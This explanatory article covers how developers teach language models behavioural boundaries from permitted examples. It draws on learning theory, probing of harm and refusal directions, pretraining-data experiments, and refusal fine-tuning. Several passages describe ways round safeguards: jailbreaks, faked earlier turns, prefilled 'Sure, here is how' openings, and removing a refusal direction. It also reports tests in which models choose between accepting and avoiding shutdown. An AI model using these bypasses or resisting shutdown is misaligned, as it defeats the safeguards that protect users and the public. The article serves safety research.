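# Teaching language models behavioral boundaries without generating boundary-crossing content

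## What boundary-crossing content is and where it enters training

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Each company that turns such a program into an assistant writes a policy that sets out which requests the assistant should decline, which it should answer, and what conduct it should avoid altogether. Boundary-crossing output is text or an action by the model that its policy forbids, such as working instructions for a nerve agent or a message designed to keep people from voting. The model crosses a boundary when it produces such output, not when a user asks for it.

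Models learn mostly from examples, which makes behavioral boundaries awkward to teach. Whether a developer must produce examples of the forbidden output to train a model to avoid it depends on the stage of training and on what counts as producing them.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in trillions of words of web pages, books and code. All the training that then turns this text predictor into an assistant is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests with target replies, and the model learns to reproduce the replies. Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two replies to the same request, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (usually another model) scores them,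 and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how Meta trained its chat model of that year. Meta pretrained the model, gave it a first round of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran repeated rounds of reinforcement learning against reward models, which learn to grade replies from preference pairs. The team kept collecting new preferences as the model changed, so that the reward models would stay reliable on its latest replies.

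Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of current practice, for a 501-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, and left detection tailored to individual harms for later models. It then trained a "safety teacher", a copy of the pretrained model with its own post-training on the company's safety policy. For the supervised part, a model with the policy in its prompt wrote several candidate replies to each request, including reasoning. A judge model removed candidates that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining replies so that their reasoning no longer recited the policy, and Reflection trained on the result with the policy removed from the prompt. The requests included plainly harmful ones, jailbreaks (prompts built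 to trick a model out of refusing) and harmless ones that look harmful. Reflection collected them in rounds, training a model, finding prompts that made it misbehave or refuse too much, and adding those prompts before training again. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's supervised data.

Reinforcement learning followed, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. The model passed a harmful task if it refused or pivoted to something safe, and passed a harmless task only if it answered. Finally, Reflection merged the safety teacher with a second teacher that had been trained on capabilities with large-scale reinforcement learning. The merger used on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes replies and learns to match the teachers' predictions on them.

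### Where forbidden text can turn up

Suppose a policy lets the model answer factual questions about elections but forbids messages meant to deceive voters. One user asks for a text message that gives residents of a district a false voting day, and another asks for one that reminds them of the real day. The honest request is a near-miss, meaning that it closely resembles a request on the other side of the boundary but differs in the feature that decides the case, which here is whether the date is true.

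The request itself usually contains nothing forbidden, but it can. A user may paste in a finished deceptive message and ask for better wording, or an attacker may fake an earlier turn in which the assistant has already complied. Reflection deliberately trains on conversations of the second kind. Their earlier turns may contain violating text, but the model learns only from the last turn, where it recovers and refuses.

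The target reply is the part a developer controls most directly. For the deceptive request, it would be a short refusal with an offer to write an accurate reminder. For the honest request, it would be the reminder itself. Both examples are safe-side data, meaning training examples whose target text is permitted, even when the request is harmful. Touvron and colleagues give an example where the user asks for a brutal, sweary roast of themselves, and the target reply declines and proposes constructive feedback. That reply is permitted text, whether or not refusing was the right decision.

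Some methods have the model write a draft and then correct it. In the election case, the model would write the false message, then replace it with a refusal after a critique of the message for sending voters to the polls on the wrong day. The draft is still content the policy forbids, and the developer has to decide whether to keep it.

In a preference pair, the deceptive message would be the rejected response and a refusal would be the preferred one. The honest request also yields a useful pair, in which an accurate reminder is preferred to a needless refusal and neither reply is deceptive.

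Reinforcement learning requires only the request to be written in advance. The false message appears in training if the model writes it, and the low score it then gets makes the model less likely to write it again. How often this happens depends partly on the choice of tasks. Reflection dropped the tasks that its fine-tuned model already handled reliably. This saves computing power, but it also leaves the requests that the model still gets wrong, in some cases by complying.

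A grader that learns from labelled examples needs both deceptive and honest messages. A grader that applies a written rule, such as a ban on messages that misstate when, where or how to vote, can start without examples because the rule describes the forbidden message without containing one. It will still read whatever the model produces.

### Three strengths of the claim

A developer who claims to teach a boundary "without boundary-crossing content" could mean any of three things, and the differences are large.

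In the weakest version, forbidden text is **never a target**. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss of the form −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where xₜ is a token, p is the probability the model assigns it given the preceding tokens, and the mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for tokens it only reads. "Never a target" means that mₜ is 0 on every forbidden token and, in the later stages, that no forbidden reply is preferred or given a high score.

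A stronger version is that forbidden text is **never in the dataset**. No stored example contains it in any role, including as context, a rejected reply or a sample for the grader. The strongest version is that forbidden text is **never generated** by a person or a model during post-training, even if it is deleted immediately.

The table takes each place in turn and shows which versions survive if forbidden text appears there.

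| Where the forbidden text appears | Never a target | Never in the dataset | Never generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or earlier turns | Holds, with masking | Fails | Fails |
| Target reply | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Draft before correction | Holds, if masked or deleted | Holds only if deleted | Fails |
| Rejected reply in a pair | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Reply sampled in reinforcement learning | Holds, if the grader scores it correctly | Holds, unless the developer keeps the samples | Fails |
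| Training data for the grader | Holds for the assistant | Fails | Fails |

Reflection's recipe is designed to meet only the weakest version of the goal, in which boundary-crossing text is never a training target. A model still writes replies that comply with harmful requests, and the judge discards them before training. The multi-turn conversations keep violating text in the dataset but mask it from the loss, and reinforcement learning samples more. Even the weakest version depends on the judge, because a harmful reply that it mistakes for a safe one becomes a training target or earns a reward.

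All three versions concern only post-training. Ordinary web text includes plenty of deceptive political messaging, and pretraining has probably exposed the model to a good deal of it.

### Why developers avoid it

Some boundary-crossing content is illegal to create. In the United Kingdom it is a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, and the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that this includes AI-generated ones. Developers risked prosecution for creating such material even to test a model's safeguards, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

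Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, offers a partial way around this. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. The tests may examine whether someone made or adapted a system to create prohibited material, or whether the system can be used to create it. A tester is protected only if the regulations are in place and the tester has an authorisation under them. The defence can cover more than child abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, also listed extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The final Act adds obscene publications and the possession of "paedophile manuals", meaning items that contain advice on abusing children sexually. A language model's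 text reply, if stored, could fall under that last offence.

The wording covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with, testing technology" but does not mention training. Unless the regulations settled the point, a company that kept its test outputs to use as rejected replies would be relying on a generous reading of "in connection with". A separate new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child abuse image-generator carries up to five years in prison. It was not yet in force in August 2026, and according to the government's factsheet, it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery, not AI developers in general.

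For this category, then, only "never generated" is safe without an authorisation. Deleting the image afterwards does not undo the creation of it.

Other material is lawful to write but dangerous to keep. A dataset of rejected answers about biological weapons can be used as a manual despite the label, and it is more useful to a thief the more capable the model that wrote it. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. The test's makers say a score of 31% beats the median expert. Such tests measure how well a model answers questions and do not show that anyone could carry out the work. Still, when a model at that level fails to refuse, its answer may well be correct. Test designers already take precautions, and Reflection notes that the Virology Capabilities Test, another of its benchmarks, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The same risk is a reason to keep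 such text out of the dataset and, in the worst cases, not to generate it at all.

People also have to read this content, either to mark which reply in a pair is worse or to check that the grader marked it correctly. PublicTechnology reported that the British government's plans for authorised testing include an expert group to support the wellbeing of researchers, because the work could affect them emotionally. The plan is a precaution and doesn't measure harm, but few people who have thought about the job would call it unnecessary. People read less of this content if a model reads it first, but they still have to read some.

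The remaining worry is that the model will copy boundary-crossing content from its training data. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every unmasked token, so training on a whole transcript that contains a deceptive draft and then its correction teaches the model to write the draft too. Masking the draft removes this direct effect, so the risk of copying is by itself a reason only for never using such content as a target.

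### Two error rates

A model can get a boundary wrong by producing boundary-crossing output or by refusing a request that the policy permits, which is called over-refusal. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with boundary-crossing output, as judged by a person or a grader. The over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the model refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe-response rate of zero but also refuses permitted requests, such as a question about when the polls close.

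Measured violation rates depend on who judges the replies as well as on the model. Touvron and colleagues had human raters look for violations in replies to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. They warned that the results depended on the choice of prompts, on subjective guidelines and raters, and on content standards that probably favoured their own model. Every failure a test finds is also boundary-crossing output, so a developer who generated none during training will generate some while checking whether the training worked. The British testing defence is meant for this situation.

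*XSTest* (2023) provides a test suite for measuring over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. It found that several leading models of the time refused many such requests, and it attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon in one setup, but in another it called the question "not meaningful" and did not answer. System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, changed this behaviour but did not fix it consistently. Those models are now old, but over-refusal persists.

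In Reflection's conversational tests, averaged over harm categories and conversation turns, Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. By the company's scoring, that is an unsafe-response rate of about 11% and an over-refusal rate of about 18%. Throughout training, lowering one rate raised the other. Reinforcement learning improved the safety teacher's performance on harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced its rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered the first measure by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. In an earlier comparison with data and recipe fixed, using a teacher with 501 billion parameters instead of 100 billion reduced over-refusal by nearly half, but the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

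## What permitted examples can teach, and what the model already knows

A developer who trains only on permitted replies gives the model many examples from one side of a boundary and none from the other. The best-known result in learning theory on this problem is that, for many kinds of boundary, no number of permitted examples is enough to find it. But the proof assumes that the learner has no prior information about where the boundary is likely to be. A language model may have such information, because it has been trained on a large part of the web before post-training begins.

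### Learning a set from its members

E. Mark Gold set out the problem in a 1967 paper, "Language Identification in the Limit". Gold treats a language as a set of strings. A teacher picks one language from a class that the learner knows in advance, and the learner has to work out which one it is. Gold's abstract, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes two ways of presenting the evidence. A "text" lists the strings of the language in any order, each at least once. An "informant" lists strings from inside and outside the language and labels each one. The learner guesses after every example. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and correct, and it must be able to do this for every language in the class. There is no limit on how long this can take, and the learner doesn't need to know when its guesses have become correct.

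For a behavioral boundary, the strings are replies and the language is the set of replies the policy permits. Safe-side data is then a text, while a dataset that also includes forbidden replies, marked as forbidden, is an informant.

Gold proved that a learner given only examples from the target language (a text) cannot learn any class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. The same class becomes learnable if the learner also sees strings labeled as outside the language (an informant). Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, trace the difficulty to over-generalization. Once the learner given a text guesses a set that is too large, every later example fits the guess, so nothing corrects it.

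Suppose, for example, that answers about a dangerous chemical come in levels of detail. Level 1 includes the fact that the substance is toxic, and each higher level adds something more practical. The policy may permit every level, or only levels 1 to k for some whole number k. The learner sees only permitted answers, and so far has seen levels 1, 2 and 4.

A cautious learner guesses that k is the highest level it has seen, which is 4. If k is really 7, the learner wrongly forbids levels 5 to 7 at first, but is right once it has seen a level 7 answer. If there is no limit, the learner is wrong at every step, because some permitted levels are always above the highest one it has seen.

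A generous learner guesses that there is no limit. If k is really 7, it will treat a level 50 answer as acceptable. It will never correct this mistake, because all later examples will be at levels 1 to 7, and those are consistent with there being no limit.

No cleverer strategy avoids this problem. Suppose one did. The teacher shows level 1 answers until the learner guesses k = 1, which it must eventually do because level 1 might be all that the policy permits. The teacher then shows level 2 answers until the learner guesses k = 2, then level 3 answers, and so on. If this continues forever, the teacher shows every level, so the correct guess is "no limit", but the learner changes its guess infinitely many times and never settles on it.

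In 1980 Dana Angluin showed exactly which classes of languages a learner can identify from permitted examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) restates her condition. Each language Lᵢ in the class must have a "tell-tale", a finite set Tᵢ of its own strings, such that no language in the class both contains Tᵢ and is a proper subset of Lᵢ. Once the learner has seen all of Tᵢ, it can safely guess Lᵢ, because the true language cannot be a proper subset of Lᵢ.

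In the example, a single answer at level k is a tell-tale for the set of levels 1 to k, because any candidate that permits level k also permits every level below it, so no smaller candidate fits. The unlimited set has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of answers has some highest level m, and the candidate that permits levels 1 to m contains the whole collection while being smaller than the unlimited set. If the developer could guarantee that some limit exists, the cautious strategy would always work.

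So the outcome depends on which boundaries the learner has to consider possible, and learning can succeed even with infinitely many candidates. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a class in which each language is the set of multiples of some whole number, and they state that their result rules out this class. This example is wrong, though the error doesn't affect their theorems. The number i is itself a tell-tale for the multiples of i, so a learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has seen will eventually be right.

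An informant also solves the problem of detail levels. The learner can assume there is no limit until it sees an answer marked as forbidden, and then place k just below the lowest forbidden level it has seen. But this requires somebody to write an answer at level k + 1 and put it in the dataset.

### Staying inside the line without finding it

A model that writes safe replies doesn't necessarily need to know where the boundary is. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed Gold's task so that the learner doesn't have to identify the language. It only has to produce new strings, and after some point all of them must belong to the language. This is possible from permitted examples alone for any countable class of infinite languages, including classes that Gold's learner can't identify. Roughly, the algorithm takes the candidate languages in a fixed order,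 discards those that the examples contradict, and writes a string from a candidate that lies inside all the surviving candidates before it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that generation is easier because a generator can keep to some infinite safe subset, whereas identification requires the complete boundary.

With detail levels, a model can easily stay safe by writing only level 1 answers, which never cross the line, whatever k is. But such a model is nearly useless to anyone who asks a permitted question at level 5. Permitted examples are therefore enough to bring the unsafe-response rate to zero, and the remaining errors are all over-refusals.

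A developer who wants to avoid that problem needs the model to cover most of the permitted set, which theorists call generation with breadth. Karbasi and colleagues summarise several papers that found this harder than plain generation, and in some cases as hard as identification. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) builds safety into the task itself and proves further impossibility results, including one for safe identification.

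### Labelled errors and hallucination detection

The theorem of Karbasi and colleagues is about detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but factually wrong statements, rather than about generating text. Let K be the set of correct statements and G the set of statements that a language model produces. The detector receives examples from K one at a time and can check whether any given statement is in G. It must eventually decide correctly whether every statement in G is also in K. The paper is about facts, but if K is instead the set of permitted statements, the detector is a safety grader.

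They proved that a detector of this kind exists for a class of languages if and only if the class is identifiable in Gold's sense. A learner that has identified K can detect hallucinations by going through all possible statements in order and looking for one that is in G but not in K. Conversely, a learner with a detector can use it to identify K. It runs the detector on each candidate language that fits the examples so far, treating the candidate as if it were a language model's output. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains K and something more. The learner picks the earliest candidate on its list that passes both checks. Since identification is impossible for most classes, so is detection from correct examples alone.

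Labelled errors reverse the result. In the second version of the game, the detector goes through every possible statement, each labelled "correct" or "incorrect". It starts by assuming the model is sound and changes its verdict as soon as it finds a statement in G labelled "incorrect". This works for every countable class.

These proofs rely on strong assumptions. The labelled stream eventually includes every incorrect statement, and the labels are never wrong. The detector has unlimited computing power and can consult the list of candidates at any time, and the model writes without prompts. Because "eventually" has no bound, the theorem gives no sample sizes, so a developer can't use it to estimate whether ten labelled errors would be enough or ten million would be needed. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs, whether noisy labels would still work,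 and whether other forms of feedback could replace labels.

They proved that correct examples alone are insufficient and that adding labelled errors is sufficient, but not that labelled errors are the only addition that would work. They therefore go somewhat further than the proof when they describe negative examples as fundamentally necessary and take the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. Experiments are needed to determine how much rejected answers help a real model.

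### Why this does not settle the matter for language models

Linguists have argued about Gold's theorem for decades, because children also seem to learn a language without being told systematically which sentences are wrong. According to Johnson (2004), many reasoned from the theorem that if children get no negative information, some other mechanism must keep them from settling on a language that is too large, and rationalists concluded that this mechanism is innate. Johnson adds that views differ about what the theorem shows. For language models, there are at least three candidates for the other mechanism, and none requires anyone to write a forbidden reply.

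One is the request. A training example marks a harmful request as beyond the line by pairing it with a refusal, and a harmless request as inside the line by pairing it with an answer. For requests, the model therefore has an informant, even though every target is permitted text. If a user asks for a level 8 answer and the target declines, the model has evidence that k is below 8 without anyone having written a level 8 answer.

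These labels are coarser than labels on replies. A general question about the chemical could get an answer at level 2 or at level 9. A target answer at level 2 doesn't show whether level 5 would also have been acceptable, or whether level 9 would have been unacceptable. Refusals can more easily teach a model which questions to decline than how far to go in answering the others.

A rule in words conveys a boundary far more efficiently than examples do. "Give no detail above level 5" is a permitted sentence, and it picks out one candidate from an infinite list. The rule works only if the learner can already tell a level 5 answer from a level 6 one. Gold's learner could do this by assumption, but a language model has to have learned it somewhere.

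The remaining candidate is what the model already knows. Gold's learner must succeed for every language in the class, even with the least helpful teacher, whereas a developer has only one policy to teach and can choose informative examples. If the model starts with a fair idea of what harm is and where people usually draw lines around it, a few examples may be enough to select the intended boundary. The obvious source of this knowledge is pretraining. Unlike children's innate endowment, it is something researchers can look for inside the model and test by changing the pretraining text.

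### Does the model represent harm apart from refusal?

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer. Subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction. A researcher can score a new request by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The researcher can also add the direction to the model's hidden states while it runs, which is called steering. Any resulting change in behavior is evidence of what the direction does.

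In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of harm in post-trained versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the full prompt, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. To separate harm from refusal, they examined cases where the models mistakenly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The hidden states for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The hidden state seemed to reflect harm at the earlier position and the coming decision at the later one.

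Clusters alone can mislead, so the team also ran a causal test. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the model answered "Certainly" for a request about making a bomb, and steering along the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The refusal direction evidently pushes the model towards refusal words regardless of what the question means, while the harm direction changes how the model classifies the request. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions is only about 0.1, where 0 means they are perpendicular.

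If this is correct, refusal training may mostly teach a model to refuse requests that it already represents as harmful. Consistent with this, the harm signal barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. But every model in the study had already had safety training, which could have produced the harm direction. In their post on the findings, the researchers leave open whether safety training teaches a deeper understanding of harm or only the outward behavior.

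*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) includes models from before that training. The study tests 12 small models, made up of three versions from each of four families: a pretrained base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a model with the refusal direction removed. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and tested it on others, including some from datasets not used in the fitting. On average, the direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The lowest result was 97.0%, for the base version of Gemma 3, and the three versions within each family differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

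The same directions look weaker as practical detectors. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, they caught about 80% of harmful ones. The base model's direction also does not always remain effective after post-training. In three model families, it worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model, but in Gemma 3 the share of harmful requests caught at that threshold fell from 75% to 18%, although the harm signal was still present in a different direction.

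A more basic reason for caution is that harmful requests use different words from harmless ones, and a probe can pick up the words alone. Llorente-Saguer removed the closing punctuation from every prompt because all the harmful prompts in one dataset ended with a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not. In the exploratory study *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace followed harm directions through 39 saved checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant. The directions scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even when the model had learned almost nothing. When the researchers had the test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, scores at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose as training went on.

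Maruyama and Pace's steering test is harder to explain by vocabulary. Directions from late in pretraining changed the finished model's refusals modestly and in the expected way, while directions from any checkpoint after post-training had begun changed them much more. Maruyama and Pace acknowledge that refusal rate is only a proxy for harm, but the most likely explanation is that pretraining gives the model a real sense of harm that is only loosely connected to its behavior, and post-training strengthens that connection.

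That sense of harm is uneven across categories of risk. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varies between categories more than the refusal direction does. In Olmo, violence lies close to the general harm direction throughout training, while privacy lies far from it. Developers can probably rely on pretraining more for some parts of a policy than for others.

### Changing what the model reads in pretraining

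If post-training relies on a concept of harm learned in pretraining, then harmful text in pretraining might make a model easier to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice.

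A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a feature i as maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|, where vᵢ is its direction as a unit vector and j runs over all the other features. Suppressing a highly entangled feature also disturbs at least one other feature. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and it became less so as the researchers added more examples of it. They hypothesize that toxicity is similarly entangled in a model trained on a clean corpus, because it is rare there.

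The language models behaved roughly as the hypothesis predicts. Probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 (lower is better) on Toxigen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. DPO is a common form of preference training.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
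|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The benefit under steering peaked at about 10% and then shrank. Strong steering also made general text prediction worse, more so for the 4chan model than for the clean one.

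Supervised fine-tuning is the row most relevant to safe-side training, and it shows a gain of less than two points. The large gains came from methods that use a contrast, such as preference training, which uses rejected replies, and steering, which needs labelled toxic text to find its direction. The fine-tuning used general instruction data, not refusals, so the comparison isn't a fair test of safe-side safety data. But it gives little support to the idea that 4chan text in pretraining makes permitted examples much more effective. The clean model also responded to steering, so it had some representation of toxicity, though C4 does contain a little toxic text.

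In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied the same question by removing harmful text from the training data. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures. Each model then had the same post-training, which included safety examples. Because further training can weaken refusals, the researchers gave each model another round of training on mathematics problems before measuring attack success, the share of harmful requests with which the model complied.

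The attack success rate was 38.8% with training on ordinary web text and 43.8% with training on only the pages that scored 0. Maini and colleagues then added three kinds of permitted text. Adding mildly harmful pages, rewritten to explain their subject with care, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Next, they had a model write dialogues for the worst pages, in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why, and the rate fell to 25.1%. Adding articles of "moral education" made from such dialogues lowered the rate to 20.0%.

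Filtering raised attack success by five points, which is the paper's most quoted surprise but its weakest evidence. Maini and colleagues infer that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns cannot learn how to respond to them. But filtering also narrows the corpus in other ways, and the measurement mixes what post-training taught with how much of it remained after the later training on mathematics. Immediately after safety training, the standard model and the fully safety-pretrained one both had attack success near zero. This suggests that training on safe replies can work without special pretraining, but it isn't evidence about a model with no knowledge of harm. The results from adding text to the corpus are more informative. Text that discusses harm without being harmful cut attack success by almost half compared with ordinary web text.

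The paper is less clear about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest increase, but its test on 300 harmless requests that look harmful showed none.

Conduct may be different from toxic language or dangerous instructions, because a developer can describe good conduct directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only what the text contained about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus about 1% machine-written documents, such as news stories, research papers and fiction. The documents showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and acting well when the stakes were high for the other.

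The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model chose the bad action. The machine-written documents covered the situations in the main questions but not those in the held-out ones.

| Pretraining text | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
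| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing randomly between two options would give a score of 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect no preference as much as a bad disposition. The 9% can't be chance, and the held-out result shows that the model had not merely memorised answers. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still scored 9%, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

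The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly touched deception or the pursuit of power, a mismatch that Tice and colleagues point out. The 34% therefore reflects post-training that did not cover the boundary in question, and safe-side examples that did cover it might have closed much of that last gap. The study also rests on one training run per model and on simple two-way choices, which measure what a model selects, not what it would do with tools and time.

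Removing text about AI improved the score in this experiment, whereas Maini and colleagues found that filtering had the opposite effect. The two results are compatible because the teams removed different material and measured different behavior. Tice and colleagues also found signs of the pattern that Li and colleagues reported. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI did better than the ordinary model, though worse than the one trained on good examples.

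They also combined the two interventions, filtering out discussion of AI and then adding the documents about good conduct. This model did about as well as the one trained on the same documents and unfiltered text. At least for this kind of boundary, then, the model did not need much text about AI misbehaving to learn from examples of AI behaving well. However, many of the good examples also discuss bad actions, since they describe an AI system that considers the bad action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses something else.

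### Is earlier harmful text necessary?

None of these teams tested whether safe-side post-training works only because the model was trained on harmful text earlier. Showing this would require training a model on no harmful text, giving it the same post-training, and finding that it fails. C4 is filtered but not completely clean, the pages that scored 0 were selected by an imperfect classifier, and the filter on AI discussion left human crime, cruelty and fraud in the corpus. A perfectly clean corpus of useful size may be impossible to assemble, and a model trained on it would lack information about much of history.

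There is good evidence that safe-side examples work partly because the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and that it has begun to do so by the end of pretraining. Without some such distinction, learning from a set of refusals would be close to Gold's problem, because the examples would be compatible with endless boundaries. Harmful text is one source of the distinction, and Li and colleagues showed that more of it can help with some methods. Text that describes harm and explains what is wrong with it seems to be another source, and in the experiments of Maini and Tice it helped more than the raw harmful text. Harmful text is therefore probably not the only source, at least for the kinds of harm that a writer can describe without committing them.

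Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which had itself learned from the web, to rewrite their harmful pages into such descriptions. Training a model on clean descriptions of harm therefore moves the exposure to an earlier model. This still helps a developer who wants to keep forbidden text out of a dataset.

A general concept of harm, whatever its source, determines only part of the policy. A model may know from pretraining that a chemical is deadly and that a recipe for it would be dangerous, but the post-training examples have to teach it whether this particular company permits answers up to level 5 or level 6.

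## Safe replies to harmful requests

The most direct way to teach a boundary from permitted text is to collect harmful requests, write a safe reply to each, and train the model to reproduce the replies. Developers usually mix these examples with ordinary instructions and answers, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse almost everything.

### What the loss rewards

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the training loss for such a mixture as

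L(θ) = −E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ], where D = D_general ∪ D_safe.

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss given earlier, where x is the request, y is the target reply, and π_θ gives the probabilities of a model with parameters θ. D_general contains ordinary instructions with their answers, and D_safe contains harmful requests with safe replies. Harmful requests appear only as x, and every target y is permitted text.

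Training on a safe reply also makes the harmful reply less likely, even though nobody has written the harmful one. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising one lowers the total of the rest. If zₖ is the model's raw score for token k and pₖ is the resulting probability, the derivative of the loss with respect to zₖ is pₖ − 1 for the target token and pₖ for every other token. Training therefore lowers the score of the most likely alternative the most. Suppose a user asks for a guide to burgling houses, and the model would begin its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and with "I'm" with probability 0.1. If the training reply begins "I'm sorry", the derivative is −0.9 for "I'm" and 0.6 for "Sure", so training raises the score of "I'm" and lowers the score of "Sure".

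Training on a safe reply directly teaches the model what to write only at the positions in that reply. A refusal doesn't directly teach it what to write after "Sure, here is how", so an attacker who can force the reply to start with those words may get the harmful content. One remedy is prefilled fine-tuning, which puts a short agreeable opening in front of the refusal so that the model also learns to refuse after it has started to comply. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this method among others.

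### A few hundred examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, a collection of conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies out of a model. The recorded replies were a mix of safe and unsafe text, and Anthropic warned against training assistants on them. Bianchi and colleagues therefore kept only the questions and had GPT-3.5-turbo write new replies, which they reviewed by hand. Most of the new replies were refusals. They also turned the questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide.

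They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples to 20,000 general ones and fine-tuned three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. One model trained without safety examples gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 safety examples lowered harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them a lot. Scores on standard benchmarks of general ability did not drop.

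A few hundred examples could hardly teach a model what harm is, so this result fits the idea that the model already has some sense of it from pretraining. A side experiment also suggests that the model could already recognize harmful content but didn't apply that distinction to instructions. Even the version without safety training replied safely when the researchers asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it wrote arguments for the same claim when they instructed it to.

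What the models learned also depended partly on the form of the examples. Models trained on safe replies to harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on safe replies to harmful instructions.

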